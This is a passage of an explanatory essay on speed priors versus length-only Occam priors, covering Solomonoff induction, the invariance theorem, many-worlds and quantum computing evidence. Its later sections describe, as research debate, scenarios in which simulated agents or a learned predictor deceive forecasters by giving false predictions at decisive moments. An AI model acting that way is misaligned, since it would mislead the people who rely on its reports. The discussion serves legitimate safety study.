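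After scaling, the probabilities of all $n$-bit strings add up to one under both priors, so if the priors differ at all, each must do better than the other on some strings. The scaled speed prior is a computable distribution, so $M$ gives it some fixed weight. The loss of $M$ can therefore exceed that of the scaled speed prior by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that computes that prior. But the loss of the scaled speed prior can exceed that of $M$ by any amount. Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which the scaled speed prior never gives the true next bit a probability above one half, so its loss grows by at least one bit per observation, while the total loss of $M$ stays below a constant.

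This is the strongest mathematical point in favour of counting length alone, but it applies only when computation is unlimited. Nobody can run $M$, and Sterkenburg argues that approximating it does not preserve the guarantee. Anyone who approximates $M$ has to decide when to stop computing and make a forecast. If a program can make that decision, the resulting method is computable and, by Putnam's argument, fails on some computable sequence. If no program can, we can't carry out the method.

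We could also penalize slowness without losing the guarantee, as long as each program's penalty stayed fixed. For example, we could subtract 5 bits from the score of a program whose running time grows like $n^2$ and 20 bits if it grows like $2^n$. The extra loss would then be at most 5 bits in the first case and 20 in the second, however long the sequence is. The speed prior loses the guarantee because its penalty keeps growing as the program runs.

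Sterkenburg questions the link between Solomonoff's theory and Occam's razor. The guarantee follows from giving every computable hypothesis some weight, and a mixture of these hypotheses with any computable positive weights is a Solomonoff prior for some choice of universal computer. He therefore doubts that the preference for short programs contributes to the theory's success.

### Short in which language?

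A program's length depends on the programming language. Kolmogorov complexity has a partial remedy, the invariance theorem. If a language $V$ can run programs written in language $U$ with the help of an interpreter of $c$ bits, then

$$K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + c$$

for every string $x$. The interpreter has a fixed length, so its share of the total shrinks as the data grow. An interpreter of 10,000 bits adds only 0.00001 bits per observation to the description of a billion observations.

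That helps with long sequences, but it may not determine which of two particular rules is simpler. A change of language could lengthen the slow rule and shorten the quick rule, each by up to $c$ bits. The slow rule is 500 bits shorter, and it is certain to stay shorter only if the interpreters in both directions each take less than 250 bits, or about 31 characters. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language is far longer. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that forecasts will agree. Solomonoff priors based on different languages approach the same probabilities if a computable process generates the data, but Sterkenburg notes that on some other sequences they never converge.

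The philosopher Sven Neth points out that two common defences of Solomonoff's theory conflict. One is that we can approximate the prior when we can't compute it, and the other is that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run. Only the uncomputable priors are sure to converge, so computable approximations based on different languages may keep disagreeing, even when the data come from a computable process. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to some Solomonoff prior, given a suitable language and limits on computation, so advice to approximate the ideal rules out very little.

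We can express a time penalty as extra program length. A language could require any program that may run for up to $2^i$ steps to begin with $i$ zeros and a 1. The slow rule would then take 451 bits and the quick rule 926, each one bit more than its Levin complexity. Ranking programs by length alone in this language would give almost exactly Levin's ranking. The Occam bound applies to this code as well as to the original one.

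The invariance theorem doesn't make the two languages equivalent, because an interpreter of fixed length can't supply the zeros. A program that runs for $2^{1,000}$ steps needs 1,000 zeros, and longer runs need more without limit. Defenders of counting length alone can fairly object that nobody would choose such a wasteful way to state a time limit. If we wrote the number $i$ in ordinary binary, a limit of $2^{50}$ steps would take about a dozen bits with Grünwald's simple code for integers. But that objection depends on which language is natural, which neither theorem determines.

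### Simplicity or scarcity?

In 1978, the computer scientist Judea Pearl examined the connection between simplicity and credibility. As Sterkenburg (2024) recounts in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Pearl allowed the complexity of a sentence to be either its length or the work needed to compute what it represents. He found that the choice made no difference, because any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. He called the role of simplicity "only incidental to the analysis".

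The statistician Cosma Shalizi illustrates this with extremely long programs in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He lists all possible rules in order and keeps only those whose serial number is $k^{k^k}$ for a prime $k$ no larger than the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, this leaves 1,229 rules. If one of them fits all the examples, the union bound limits its error rate to about 0.1 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for a 400-bit rule. Yet the last of these rules has a serial number so large that writing down how many digits it has takes nearly 40,000 digits.

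These rules aren't complex in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short program can calculate the serial number from $k$ and then construct the rule. But if we instead chose 1,229 rules of a million bits each by tossing coins, almost certainly none would have a much shorter description, and any that fitted all the examples would have the same ceiling of 0.1 per cent. The guarantee comes from the small number of candidates, and their running time doesn't affect it.

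But such a list would be nearly useless, because a rule chosen by tossing coins has almost no chance of fitting 10,000 examples. This point is central to a recent dispute. In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses in a class. It needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm if it considers no more hypotheses, so Herrmann concluded that the theorem doesn't justify a preference for simplicity.

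Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses, since we can always write the same rule in a longer way. More importantly, they argue that a small set of candidates helps only if it contains the true rule or a good approximation to it. If we search by length, we can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until one fits, and we are certain to reach the true rule eventually. A learner who starts with an arbitrary set needs to know something about the true rule to be sure that the set contains it. Shalizi sympathises with much of their reply but thinks that Herrmann's algorithms are well defined. He thinks that both these and the original Occam algorithms depend on how we write the hypotheses down.

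Keinath-Esmail and Louis acknowledge that any other measure that rises in steps from a natural minimum could replace length. The sum of length and the logarithm of running time is one such measure, and Levin's search works by raising a limit on that sum.

Herrmann also remarked that the theorem would be more interesting if its converse held, meaning that anything learnable could be learned by finding short rules. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved a partial converse in 1990. If a learner finds a rule that is usually right, and we can attach a list of the examples it gets wrong, the combined rule fits every example and stays fairly short when there are few exceptions. In their version, the length of the combined rule depended on $\delta$, the accepted chance of failure. Keinath-Esmail removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023). The converse shows that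 a method based on short rules exists for many learnable problems, but not that it works better than other methods. Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore see it as practical support for such methods and agree with Herrmann that it does not justify Occam's razor as a guide to what is true.

### Simplicity as a strategy

Sterkenburg defends a more modest role for simplicity. He measures the simplicity of a whole class of rules by its VC dimension, which doesn't depend on how we write the rules. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is three for rules that divide a plane with a straight line. It is infinite for rules based on sine waves, although each wave has only one adjustable number, because we can choose arbitrarily large sets of points and still find a wave to fit each possible labelling. The VC dimension doesn't depend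 on running time either, since a fast program and a slow program that always give the same labels implement the same rule.

A learner who chooses the best-fitting rule in a class is guaranteed to come close to the best rule in that class only if the class has a finite VC dimension, and needs fewer examples if that dimension is small. In his 2024 paper, Sterkenburg concludes that we should use the simplest class that our background knowledge allows. He calls this a "means-ends" argument because it gives anyone who wants the guarantee a reason to prefer simplicity, without assuming that the truth is simple.

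Sterkenburg's later draft extends the argument to cases where no small class seems adequate. We arrange a large class as a series of increasingly large classes and penalize a rule according to the first class that contains it. One of his examples uses 100 classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Compared with the margin of error without the series, the margin is about half as large if a good rule turns up in the 25th class, and only 2 per cent larger if the only good rules are in the last. We also learn which case we are in, because it is a sign that we chose the series badly if an early class fits badly or the chosen rule comes from a very late class.

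The philosopher John Norton objects that arguments from simplicity are substitutes for facts about the subject. On his view, a series that starts with straight lines works well only where the processes that produce straight lines are common or strong. Sterkenburg agrees that a well-chosen series gives better guarantees, but argues that using one is sensible even when we are unsure it suits the subject. This reasoning would also support a series that put fast rules before slower ones, if each class in it had a finite VC dimension. It is a reason to commit to some order in advance, but the choice between length and running time still depends on what we know about the problem.

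In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) writes that he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He asks why scientists should choose one hypothesis at all when several fit the data, and suggests reporting the range of predictions instead. With the two spam filters, that would mean setting aside the emails they classify differently. The Occam bound limits these to about one in eleven.

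Shalizi thinks that Occam's razor is about truth, so theorems about prediction don't address it. We may even predict better with a model we know is wrong, if the correct one takes too much data to fit. He would rather ask why always choosing the simplest theory should lead to the truth more reliably than choosing, say, the theory with the fewest letter e's. In *Occam's Razor* (2016), he favours the philosopher Kevin Kelly's answer that choosing the simplest theory reaches the truth faster, though he finds some of Kelly's definitions of "complexity" and "faster" unconvincing.

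On Kelly's account, speed means changing our minds less often on the way to the truth. For example, someone counting the species in a wood might always answer with the number seen so far. They would then change the answer only when a new species appears, whereas if they guessed at extra species, they might have to change it for other reasons too. This kind of speed is unrelated to how long a theory takes to compute. Kelly's defence of Occam's razor works for choices such as how many terms an equation needs, but he does not extend it to guessing an arbitrary computable function, which is the setting of Solomonoff's theory and the speed priors.

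## Whether the physical world looks cheap to compute

If hypotheses lose probability for taking many steps or using a lot of memory, the theories that survive in physics should mostly describe worlds that are easy to simulate. We can check this against the theories physicists have chosen over the centuries. *Efficient Induction* distinguishes three quantities: the length of a hypothesis, the size of the universe it describes, and the computation needed to advance that universe by one step. MDL counts only the length. Astronomers have repeatedly raised their estimates of the universe's size, and quantum mechanics raised the computation needed per step.

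### The growing universe

Yudkowsky's main reason for ignoring steps and memory was that they aren't mutually exclusive possibilities. *Decoherence is Simple* adds a historical reason. When some people suggested that nebulae, then seen as faint smudges through telescopes, were distant galaxies, others invoked Occam's razor against the idea because it implied so many extra stars. Many of the nebulae were galaxies. The known universe has grown repeatedly, and anyone who treated the larger universe as less probable would have been wrong each time. Scientists also found enough evidence to believe that a gram of hydrogen contains about $6 \times 10^{23}$ atoms. Yudkowsky asks how much evidence we would need for a theory with that many separate laws.

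This record isn't a fair sample. Better telescopes can only add to the known universe, so a list of such discoveries was bound to favor larger universes. It also leaves out cases in which the theory that posited less won. Nineteenth-century astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's motion, and general relativity later explained it without one. Many physicists once assumed that the universe had always existed, but the evidence now puts its age at 13.8 billion years, which leaves far less history to compute.

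Even a biased record can rule out a severe penalty. Suppose there are a trillion galaxies instead of one, and that the computation grows in proportion. A logarithmic penalty is then 40 bits, which forty independent observations would cancel if each were twice as likely if the nebulae are galaxies as if they are not. With a penalty of one bit per galaxy, astronomers would have needed a trillion such observations, but they settled the question in the 1920s with far fewer. For the gram of hydrogen, the logarithmic penalty is 79 bits, while a penalty of one bit per atom would have made the atomic theory unbelievable whatever chemists found.

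The logarithm of the running time stays small even for the visible universe. Schmidhuber cites a physical limit of about $10^{51}$ operations per second for each kilogram of matter. The visible universe contains roughly $10^{53}$ kilograms of ordinary matter and is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old, so it can have performed at most about $10^{122}$ operations. If a computer could simulate each operation in one step, the penalty would be about 400 bits, or fifty characters of program text.

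### A spaceship beyond the horizon

Yudkowsky also imagines watching a spaceship leave. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, the ship will eventually cross a horizon beyond which it can never affect us again. A theory in which the ship vanishes at that point contains fewer objects and matches the ordinary theory on everything we will ever observe, but it needs an extra law to delete the ship, because the ship consists of particles that have obeyed the same laws in every experiment. That law makes the theory longer, so if we count length alone, the ship probably continues to exist.

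With a logarithmic penalty on computation, the simplest hypothesis is still that a ship continues to exist after it crosses the horizon. Leaving out a ship of a million kilograms would save about one part in $10^{47}$ of the computation, which hardly changes the logarithm. If the whole universe is a thousand times larger than the visible part, deleting everything beyond the horizon would reduce the penalty by about 10 bits, but a law that specifies one observer's horizon would almost certainly take more than that to state. If the universe is $10^{30}$ times larger, the reduction is about 100 bits, and it is less clear whether the extra law would take more bits than it saves.

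With a penalty of one bit per memory cell, adding a law that deletes the ship would lower the total penalty as soon as the ship filled more cells than the law had bits. We would then be confident that the crew had ceased to exist, and we could never make an observation that showed we were wrong.

### Many-worlds and the cost of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is a harder test. It describes a system by a wave function, which assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of the system's parts. If $n$ particles each have two possible states, there are $2^n$ amplitudes. For 300 particles that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

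On the Copenhagen interpretation, the wave function collapses to a single outcome when measured. On the many-worlds interpretation it never collapses, and the measuring device and the person reading it become part of the wave function, which divides into branches with different outcomes. Critics say that adding all these worlds violates Occam's razor. Yudkowsky replies that a theory only has to state its laws, and that many-worlds doesn't need a rule for collapse. He accepts that simulating many-worlds would take a lot of memory, but says that simulating the wave function is "exponentially expensive in any flavor of quantum mechanics". A collapse theory also has to keep track of every amplitude until the measurement.

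Most computer scientists believe that a classical computer needs exponential time to simulate quantum systems in general, though nobody has proved it. It doesn't need exponential memory, because a program can find the probability of an outcome by adding up the contributions of the histories that lead to it one at a time, reusing the same memory. A memory penalty therefore grows with the number of branches only if the program stores them all at once.

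Even a logarithmic time penalty is severe here, because the logarithm of $2^n$ is $n$. The penalty was 40 bits for a trillion galaxies, but it is about 1,000 bits for an exact simulation of 1,000 entangled particles. After $k$ measurements with two outcomes each, a program that follows every branch has about $2^k$ times as much to compute as one that keeps a single branch, so its penalty is about $k$ bits larger. With enough measurements, this outweighs any bits saved by leaving out the collapse rule. A speed prior based on a classical computer therefore gives a strong reason to reject many-worlds that counting length alone does not.

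### Picking out an observer

A short program can print the digits of π forever, and mathematicians expect any finite record of observations to appear somewhere among them. But to describe our own record this way, we would also have to say where it starts, which would usually take about as many bits as the record itself. Some critics of the case for many-worlds similarly object that the length of a program that prints every branch doesn't include the bits needed to find ours.

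The bits needed to pick out our branch don't favour collapse, because a collapse program needs random bits to settle which outcomes occurred. After 1,000 measurements with two equally likely outcomes, either task takes 1,000 bits. The remaining difference is that a collapse program needs a rule for collapsing the wave function, while a program without collapse needs a rule for dividing it into branches and reading off what an observer in one of them sees. Neither rule has an agreed exact form, so it is unclear which is shorter.

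Even when only length counts, a large universe can require a longer program, because the program has to locate the observer. *The presumptuous philosopher* points out that a location takes more bits to specify when observers are spread more thinly. If only one galaxy in a trillion contained our record, specifying which one would take 40 bits, the same as the logarithmic penalty for computing them all. If every galaxy contained a copy, the program could point to any of them.

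Yudkowsky claimed that we could write the many-worlds and Copenhagen interpretations as programs and "count the lines of code". *A note on the description complexity of physical theories*, a LessWrong post, objects that theories with the same predictions shouldn't differ in probability, as with the sorting programs discussed earlier. For example, a program for classical mechanics could use either Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which are mathematically equivalent. The post suggests giving each theory the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Many-worlds and Copenhagen currently make the same testable predictions, so they would count as one hypothesis.

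Commenters replied that many-worlds and Copenhagen can, in principle, make different predictions. Suppose a quantum computer simulates a person who sees which of two slits an electron went through, then reverses the calculation so that the person forgets before the electron hits a screen. Many-worlds predicts an interference pattern. Copenhagen's prediction depends on whether the simulated person counts as an observer. The post's author later called the post "horribly confused on some levels".

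Aaronson argues in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism* that earlier discoveries that the universe is larger than people thought don't give many-worlds much support either. He agrees that many-worlds doesn't violate Occam's razor. But a single experiment could rule out the other branches, for example by showing that quantum mechanics fails where gravity becomes important, whereas it is hard to imagine any discovery that would put the Earth back at the centre of the solar system. He put the odds that quantum mechanics still holds where gravity becomes important at about even. He also points out that a traveller could look down on the planets from outside, but nobody could look at the branches that way.

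### Observers per unit of computation

If we penalize branches, we count the ones we don't see as wasted computation. Jessica Taylor drops that assumption in *a computational complexity argument for many worlds*. She proposes that we are more likely to find ourselves in a universe that produces many observers per step of computation. For example, aliens might simulate many universes, rerun the ones that take less computation more often, and then choose an observer at random.

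Taylor assumes that quantum computers can solve some problems far faster than classical ones, and that we can build them in our universe. She compares four cases, with $10^{15}$ observers in each branch.

| Computer that runs the universe | Observers in one branch | Observers in every branch |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Very few observers per step | Many observers per step |
| Quantum | Many observers per step | Many observers per step |

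A classical computer has to compute the other branches anyway, so most of its work is wasted if only one branch contains observers. Taylor prefers the combination of a classical computer and many branches, because classical computation is simpler to specify and she thinks a prior shouldn't depend on what physicists have discovered. She isn't confident in this conclusion and expects her rule about observers to be the most disputed step.

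*Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* uses a similar idea to argue against many-worlds. It gives step $t$ of a classical computation a weight of $1/t^2$, so observers count for more if the computer reaches them early. Suppose the world splits in two at every tick. At tick $N$ there are $2^N$ branches, and the computer reaches them after about $2^N$ steps. Each branch has a weight of about $2^{-2N}$, so their total weight is about $2^{-N}$. Observers like us would therefore be extremely improbable unless many-worlds is false or classical computers can simulate quantum physics quickly.

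That argument depends on squaring the position. If the weight were one over the position instead, the total would stay about the same at every tick. A commenter also objects that a computer could save time by simulating one brain in detail and only approximating the rest of the universe.

### Schmidhuber's predictions

Schmidhuber draws more specific conclusions from his speed prior. If a deterministic computer produces our universe, anything in it that looks random must come from a short, fast pseudorandom generator. The timing of a neutron's decay should follow a hidden pattern, which might connect it to neutrons far away. Measurements on entangled particles should also follow a hidden pattern.

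Schmidhuber also predicts that the universe won't last many times longer than it already has, though we can only test this by waiting. Under FAST, each doubling of the running time halves the probability, so the chance of the universe lasting $2^n$ times its present age is at most $2^{-n}$. Its chance of reaching 14.2 trillion years would be less than one in a thousand, although astronomers expect the smallest stars to shine for trillions of years. He makes an exception if the early universe was much harder to compute than later stages.

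In 2003, Schmidhuber predicted that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", because it would need exponentially growing resources. In a later Serious Science lecture, *Speed Prior*, he said that machines for simulating quantum systems might work, but that general-purpose ones that could break codes would not.

Physicists haven't found the hidden pattern that Schmidhuber predicts in radioactive decay. Some reported small seasonal changes in decay rates, but more careful measurements didn't confirm them. The failure to find a pattern is only weak evidence against him, because a good pseudorandom generator passes every practical test. Gaps in the data make a pattern even harder to find. The sequence from 1 to 100 is easy to recognise in full, but not from 7, 19, 54 and 57 alone. Schmidhuber concedes that the prediction is easier to confirm than to refute, since nobody can set a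 date by which a search should have succeeded.

### Bell experiments

Experiments on entangled pairs restrict the possible generators more tightly. In a Bell experiment, two distant stations each receive one particle of a pair, choose between two measurements, and obtain a 0 or a 1. A round counts as a win if the results match, unless both stations chose the second measurement, in which case the results must differ. If each particle carries its own instructions and no signal passes between them, the stations win at most 75 per cent of the time. Quantum mechanics allows about 85 per cent, and experiments have exceeded the 75 per cent limit. These results rule out separate generators in the two particles, but not a generator that takes both choices into account. Schmidhuber says such a generator may produce the pattern.

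Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, prove that such a generator would make faster-than-light messages possible. In their proof, Alice and Bob are at separate stations, and a program calculates Bob's results from both of their choices within a known limit on running time. In some rounds they make choices agreed in advance, and Bob searches the programs that run within the limit for the first that reproduces all his results so far. In the other rounds, Alice's choice is a bit of her message, and Bob uses his current program to find a measurement whose result would reveal that bit.

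Alice and Bob alternate between learning and sending on a schedule that no program within the limit can predict, since otherwise the particles could behave differently during learning than during sending. Bob picks a wrong program only finitely many times. After that he can read Alice's message, and if they are far enough apart, he receives it before light could reach him.

Physicists have never observed faster-than-light signalling, so Bendersky and colleagues conclude that some physical processes are truly unpredictable. But to receive a message, Bob might have to try an astronomical number of programs, and he never knows when he has found the right one. If he received no message in a real experiment, that would therefore be little evidence of unpredictability.

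A universe that a single program computes in full could also escape the argument. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) proves that the results must be uncomputable if the choices of measurement are incompressible and no signals pass. In Schmidhuber's universe, the program that produces the results also produces the choices, so the choices are compressible. The program could also run for longer than the limit that Alice and Bob assumed, and therefore predict their schedule. His view can hold only if the program coordinates the particles with the decisions of the people measuring them. Many-worlds avoids the problem because every result occurs, so there is no single sequence for Bob to learn.

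### Quantum computers in 2025 and 2026

The evidence is worse for the prediction about quantum computers. *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources* (Kretschmer, Grewal and DeCross, 2025) reports solving a task with 12 qubits and proves that every classical method needs at least 62 bits of memory for it, so no better classical algorithm can overturn the result.

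In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced computations beyond the leading classical simulation methods, with checks that the answers were accurate. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* also describes two experiments with other groups. Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, reports that IBM challenged others to prove it wrong. Starr (2026), in *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*, describes a later calculation that might take a supercomputer a century. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, describes another, run on 70 error-corrected qubits, that would take ordinary supercomputers years.

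These results also count against other sceptics. In a comment on Aaronson's *My talk at Columbia University*, the mathematician Gil Kalai recalls that Levin was among those who thought fast factoring too fantastic to be possible. Kalai has argued that noisy quantum computers are too primitive to produce good error-correcting codes, which is hard to reconcile with 70 error-corrected qubits. Breaking today's encryption would take more than a thousand such qubits, so Schmidhuber's prediction about code-breaking remains open.

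How much a speed prior loses depends on what we apply it to. Suppose we apply a logarithmic penalty only to the data from that experiment. A century of computing at $10^{18}$ operations a second is about $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations, which gives a penalty of 91 bits. If a rule that made the quantum computer fail took 20 bits to state, the prior would have favoured failure by 71 bits, and the machine's success would count heavily against the prior. If the rule took more than 91 bits, the prior would have favoured success.

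Schmidhuber applies his prior to the whole universe, where the same experiment makes no noticeable difference. Suppose that simulating everything else takes $10^{122}$ steps, which assumes that approximations are good enough for ordinary matter. Adding $3 \times 10^{27}$ steps leaves the logarithm almost unchanged. A quantum computer would dominate the total only if it had at least about 400 error-corrected qubits and ran a calculation with no classical shortcut. Beyond that, each extra qubit would add about one bit to the penalty, so 1,000 qubits would add roughly 600 bits. If simulating the rest of the universe takes fewer steps, the quantum computer would begin to matter with fewer qubits.

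### Which penalties the evidence counts against

| Use of computation | Effect of the physical evidence |
|---|---|
| One bit per step or memory cell, as a claim about which worlds are likely | Astronomy and chemistry count strongly against it |
| Logarithmic time penalty, whole universe, classical computer | Weak evidence against it so far, but a large enough quantum computer would be strong evidence |
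| Logarithmic time penalty, whole universe, quantum computer | Almost none, since the penalty is at most about 400 bits |
| Speed prior as a method of prediction | The theorems still hold, but may not cover data from quantum computers |
| Computing budget, or computation counted only in use | None, since neither implies that costly worlds are unlikely |

The guarantee that Filan and colleagues proved may not cover the hardest quantum calculations, because most researchers doubt that a classical program can estimate the probabilities of their outcomes in polynomial time.

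Basing the penalty on a quantum computer removes most of the conflict with physics, but we would be choosing that computer because of what physicists have already found. As with memory, the choice between a classical and a quantum computer can change running time enormously, so people who penalize running time have to defend their choice of computer in a way that people who count only length do not.

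Aaronson takes a middle position on whether to penalize physical theories for being hard to compute: "We can't be too dogmatic about this, or we'd rule out quantum computing". He is more willing to reject theories that would let us quickly solve NP-complete problems, a class of puzzles whose answers are easy to check but apparently hard to find. He compares the impossibility of solving them quickly to the impossibility of sending signals faster than light. Such a rule limits what we could compute using physics, but it doesn't make a universe less probable for being large or hard to simulate.

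## Short programs that simulate reasoning agents

Some people would penalize running time even if physics turned out to need enormous amounts of computation, because they worry that someone could manipulate a predictor that ignores it. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the shortest programs that fit our data may simulate whole universes, and that intelligent inhabitants of those universes could find ways to influence our forecasts. The argument is informal, and nobody can test it directly because nobody can run the Solomonoff prior. Most of the debate is in forum posts, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists many of them.

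### How agents could influence a forecast

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) imagines using the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate our universe from the beginning and print what that person types, but it could need many bits to locate them. Another program could simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants make predictions about ours.

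Xu estimates the length of the second program using the Game of Life. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written its rule in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, which is a guess, since nobody has shown that such a small pattern does. Xu allows another 2 bytes for an output rule, such as reading one cell at regular intervals. With the shortest version of the Game of Life rule, the total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

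The program doesn't have to mention our world or describe the inhabitants, who develop as it runs. If the inhabitants discovered that their physics was simple, they could infer that their universe had substantial weight in some Solomonoff priors. They might then look for places where people base important decisions on such a prior, predict the data there, and write the predictions where a short output rule would read them.

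Choosing targets in this way could save bits. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a language in which the inhabitants' universe is especially short to describe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the inhabitants could give each remaining target between a billion and a trillion times as much weight, which would save 30 to 40 bits. Critics reply that a program could apply the same restriction without simulating anybody. Christiano thinks describing a prior within itself would usually take more bits than describing a simple universe with life in it.

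The simulated inhabitants would predict accurately until a decision they cared about, and then change the output. Adding an instruction to give a false prediction on a certain date would make an accurate program longer, but this program needs no such instruction because the inhabitants decide when to lie. It may have to simulate billions of years of history before it prints anything useful, but the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize running time.

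The prior's error bound limits how many wrong forecasts manipulation can cause, but it doesn't determine when they occur. A single wrong forecast could still do damage if an irreversible decision depends on it.

### Where the argument could fail

The inhabitants may be unable to control what the program prints. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen and Christiano debate this for a machine that simulates a universe on its work tapes and writes to a separate output tape. The inhabitants can't tell from inside the universe what appears on the output tape, and for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally short one writes a 0. In Cohen's example, a machine with ten internal states has 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Even inhabitants who knew everything else about the machine would face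 $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

Christiano replies that the honest program has a similar problem, because hardly any output rules would print the readings of one particular camera on Earth. The inhabitants can ignore the rules they can't affect and write their message in many places at once, such as the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter. They don't need to know which rule applies, as long as the rules they can influence have more total weight than those that read the camera. He concedes that the camera has one advantage, because it exists earlier in history, when a rule has fewer interesting things to pick out. Neither of them calculates the weights, so they disagree about which output rules seem likely to be short.

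The inhabitants also can't compute the Solomonoff prior, or simulate anyone who does. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that they could study only practical approximations to it. People who need forecasts would choose approximations that favour fast programs and so give little weight to one that simulates a universe. The inhabitants could therefore influence only the Solomonoff prior, which they can't compute, and not the practical methods they understand. A commenter replies that one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. If nostalgebraist is right, practical predictors are protected from the inhabitants' influence because they already count running time.

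Another reply is that the prior may be correct. If we are probably in a simulation whose creators intend to interfere, our forecasts should take that into account. Wyeth used to hold this view but now thinks that Christiano's argument has some force (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025). Solomonoff's theory doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. A program that predicts the data by modeling our world directly therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine rather than from inside a star. Agents who wanted to influence decisions would choose such sensors anyway, so a program that simulates those agents might need fewer bits for this.

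Wyeth still doubts that the argument works. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enough computing power to simulate many worlds, and its inhabitants must care about influencing ours. Our forecaster would also assign less probability over time to the hypothesis that they interfere. There are few short descriptions, so the moments that a short description can pick out become rarer. Each one that passes without interference is evidence against the hypothesis. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably can't be manipulated in practice.

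### How severe would a time penalty have to be?

Levin's logarithmic penalty might not exclude these programs, since it adds only about 400 bits even for the visible universe's $10^{122}$ operations. With Xu's 128 bits, the total is about 530. If the inhabitants had to run a trillion simulations of that size, the penalty would grow by 40 bits. A program that simulated our whole universe directly would have a similar penalty. A fast predictor built from approximations would have a smaller penalty, but its program could easily be thousands of bits longer.

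A penalty proportional to the number of steps would exclude any program that had to simulate the evolution of life. At one bit per $10^{100}$ steps, a run of $10^{122}$ steps would add $10^{22}$ bits. But a program could contain a compact artificial reasoner from the start. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to state and a fast approximation to them takes 100,000. Instead of stating the approximation directly, a program could contain the laws and a reasoner that derives the approximation from them. If the reasoner took 20,000 bits, this program would take only 21,000. The reasoner might do only harmless scientific work, or it might have aims of its own.

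Some people hope that a penalty on running time would help. They argue that a general reasoner runs more slowly than a program designed for one task, and that giving the reasoner a reason to deceive us would make its program longer. Others answer that on some computers a reasoner could write new code and run it at full speed, and that its aims might arise without any extra instructions. Nobody has settled this by proof or experiment.

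Choosing the right rate is also hard. Suppose an AI system works in separate episodes and penalizes each of its world models for the number of steps the model uses per episode. With an extremely severe penalty, the preferred model copies random bits, which is harmless but useless. As we relax the penalty, the forecasts improve, and at some point a manipulative model might become the preferred one. If we started with a severe penalty and relaxed it slowly, we would need to know where to stop, and trial and error isn't safe if one mistake could be disastrous.

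In this design, the penalty for a model stays fixed while the benefit of accurate forecasts grows with each episode. If a slow model has a penalty 1,000 bits larger than a fast one's but saves one bit per episode, it overtakes the fast model after 1,000 episodes. No such penalty would exclude accurate slow models forever. Supporters of the design say the penalty only has to decide between two equally accurate models when one takes longer because it also simulates manipulative agents. They have a proof that one setting is enough in the long run, but it relies on an assumption about which models the prior favours.

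A fixed computing budget has similar limits. One commenter on Wyeth's post suggests capping the length and running time of programs, because the usual error bound then applies relative to the best program within the budget. Another objects that no program within a realistic budget could fully simulate our universe. The winning program might therefore be a learning system with its own goals, and it could wait for an important moment before making a false forecast.

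Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with Xu's post, argues that speed priors and neural networks are vulnerable too. She thinks manipulation requires only that the predictor favor simple explanations, consider hypotheses about its own observations, and be intelligent enough to work out who might be simulating it. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes a superintelligent adviser that predicts whether people will later approve of going to war. The adviser concludes that it is probably in a simulation and predicts what the simulators would show it. Matolcsi's main remedy is to weight each possibility by how much the decision matters there, since a decision in the real world affects far more than one in a brief simulation. Penalizing slow programs might not help here, because the adviser can reason about simulations without running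 one.

### Memorized answers and general rules

Even if no program contains agents, a severe time penalty can favour a stored table over a rule that would predict new data, as in the three-program example. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) gives an example with spheres bouncing in a box. The shortest rule checks every pair for collisions, while a faster one checks only spheres that started near each other. With 1,000 spheres, the shortest rule checks 499,500 pairs, and the faster one checks about 5,000 if each sphere has ten neighbours. Both rules fit the data if the spheres have so far collided only with their neighbours, but the faster one fails once the spheres mix.

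Hubinger also replies to this objection that if the training data included enough mixing, the fast rule would no longer fit them, and that a moderate penalty that also counts length might avoid the problem. He cites some experimental evidence against choosing the smallest neural network that fits the data. As networks grow, their errors on new data can peak at about the size where they first fit all the training examples. But a larger network may be wider and no deeper, so this is evidence against penalizing total computation, not necessarily the number of successive steps.

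### Reporting knowledge or imitating a person

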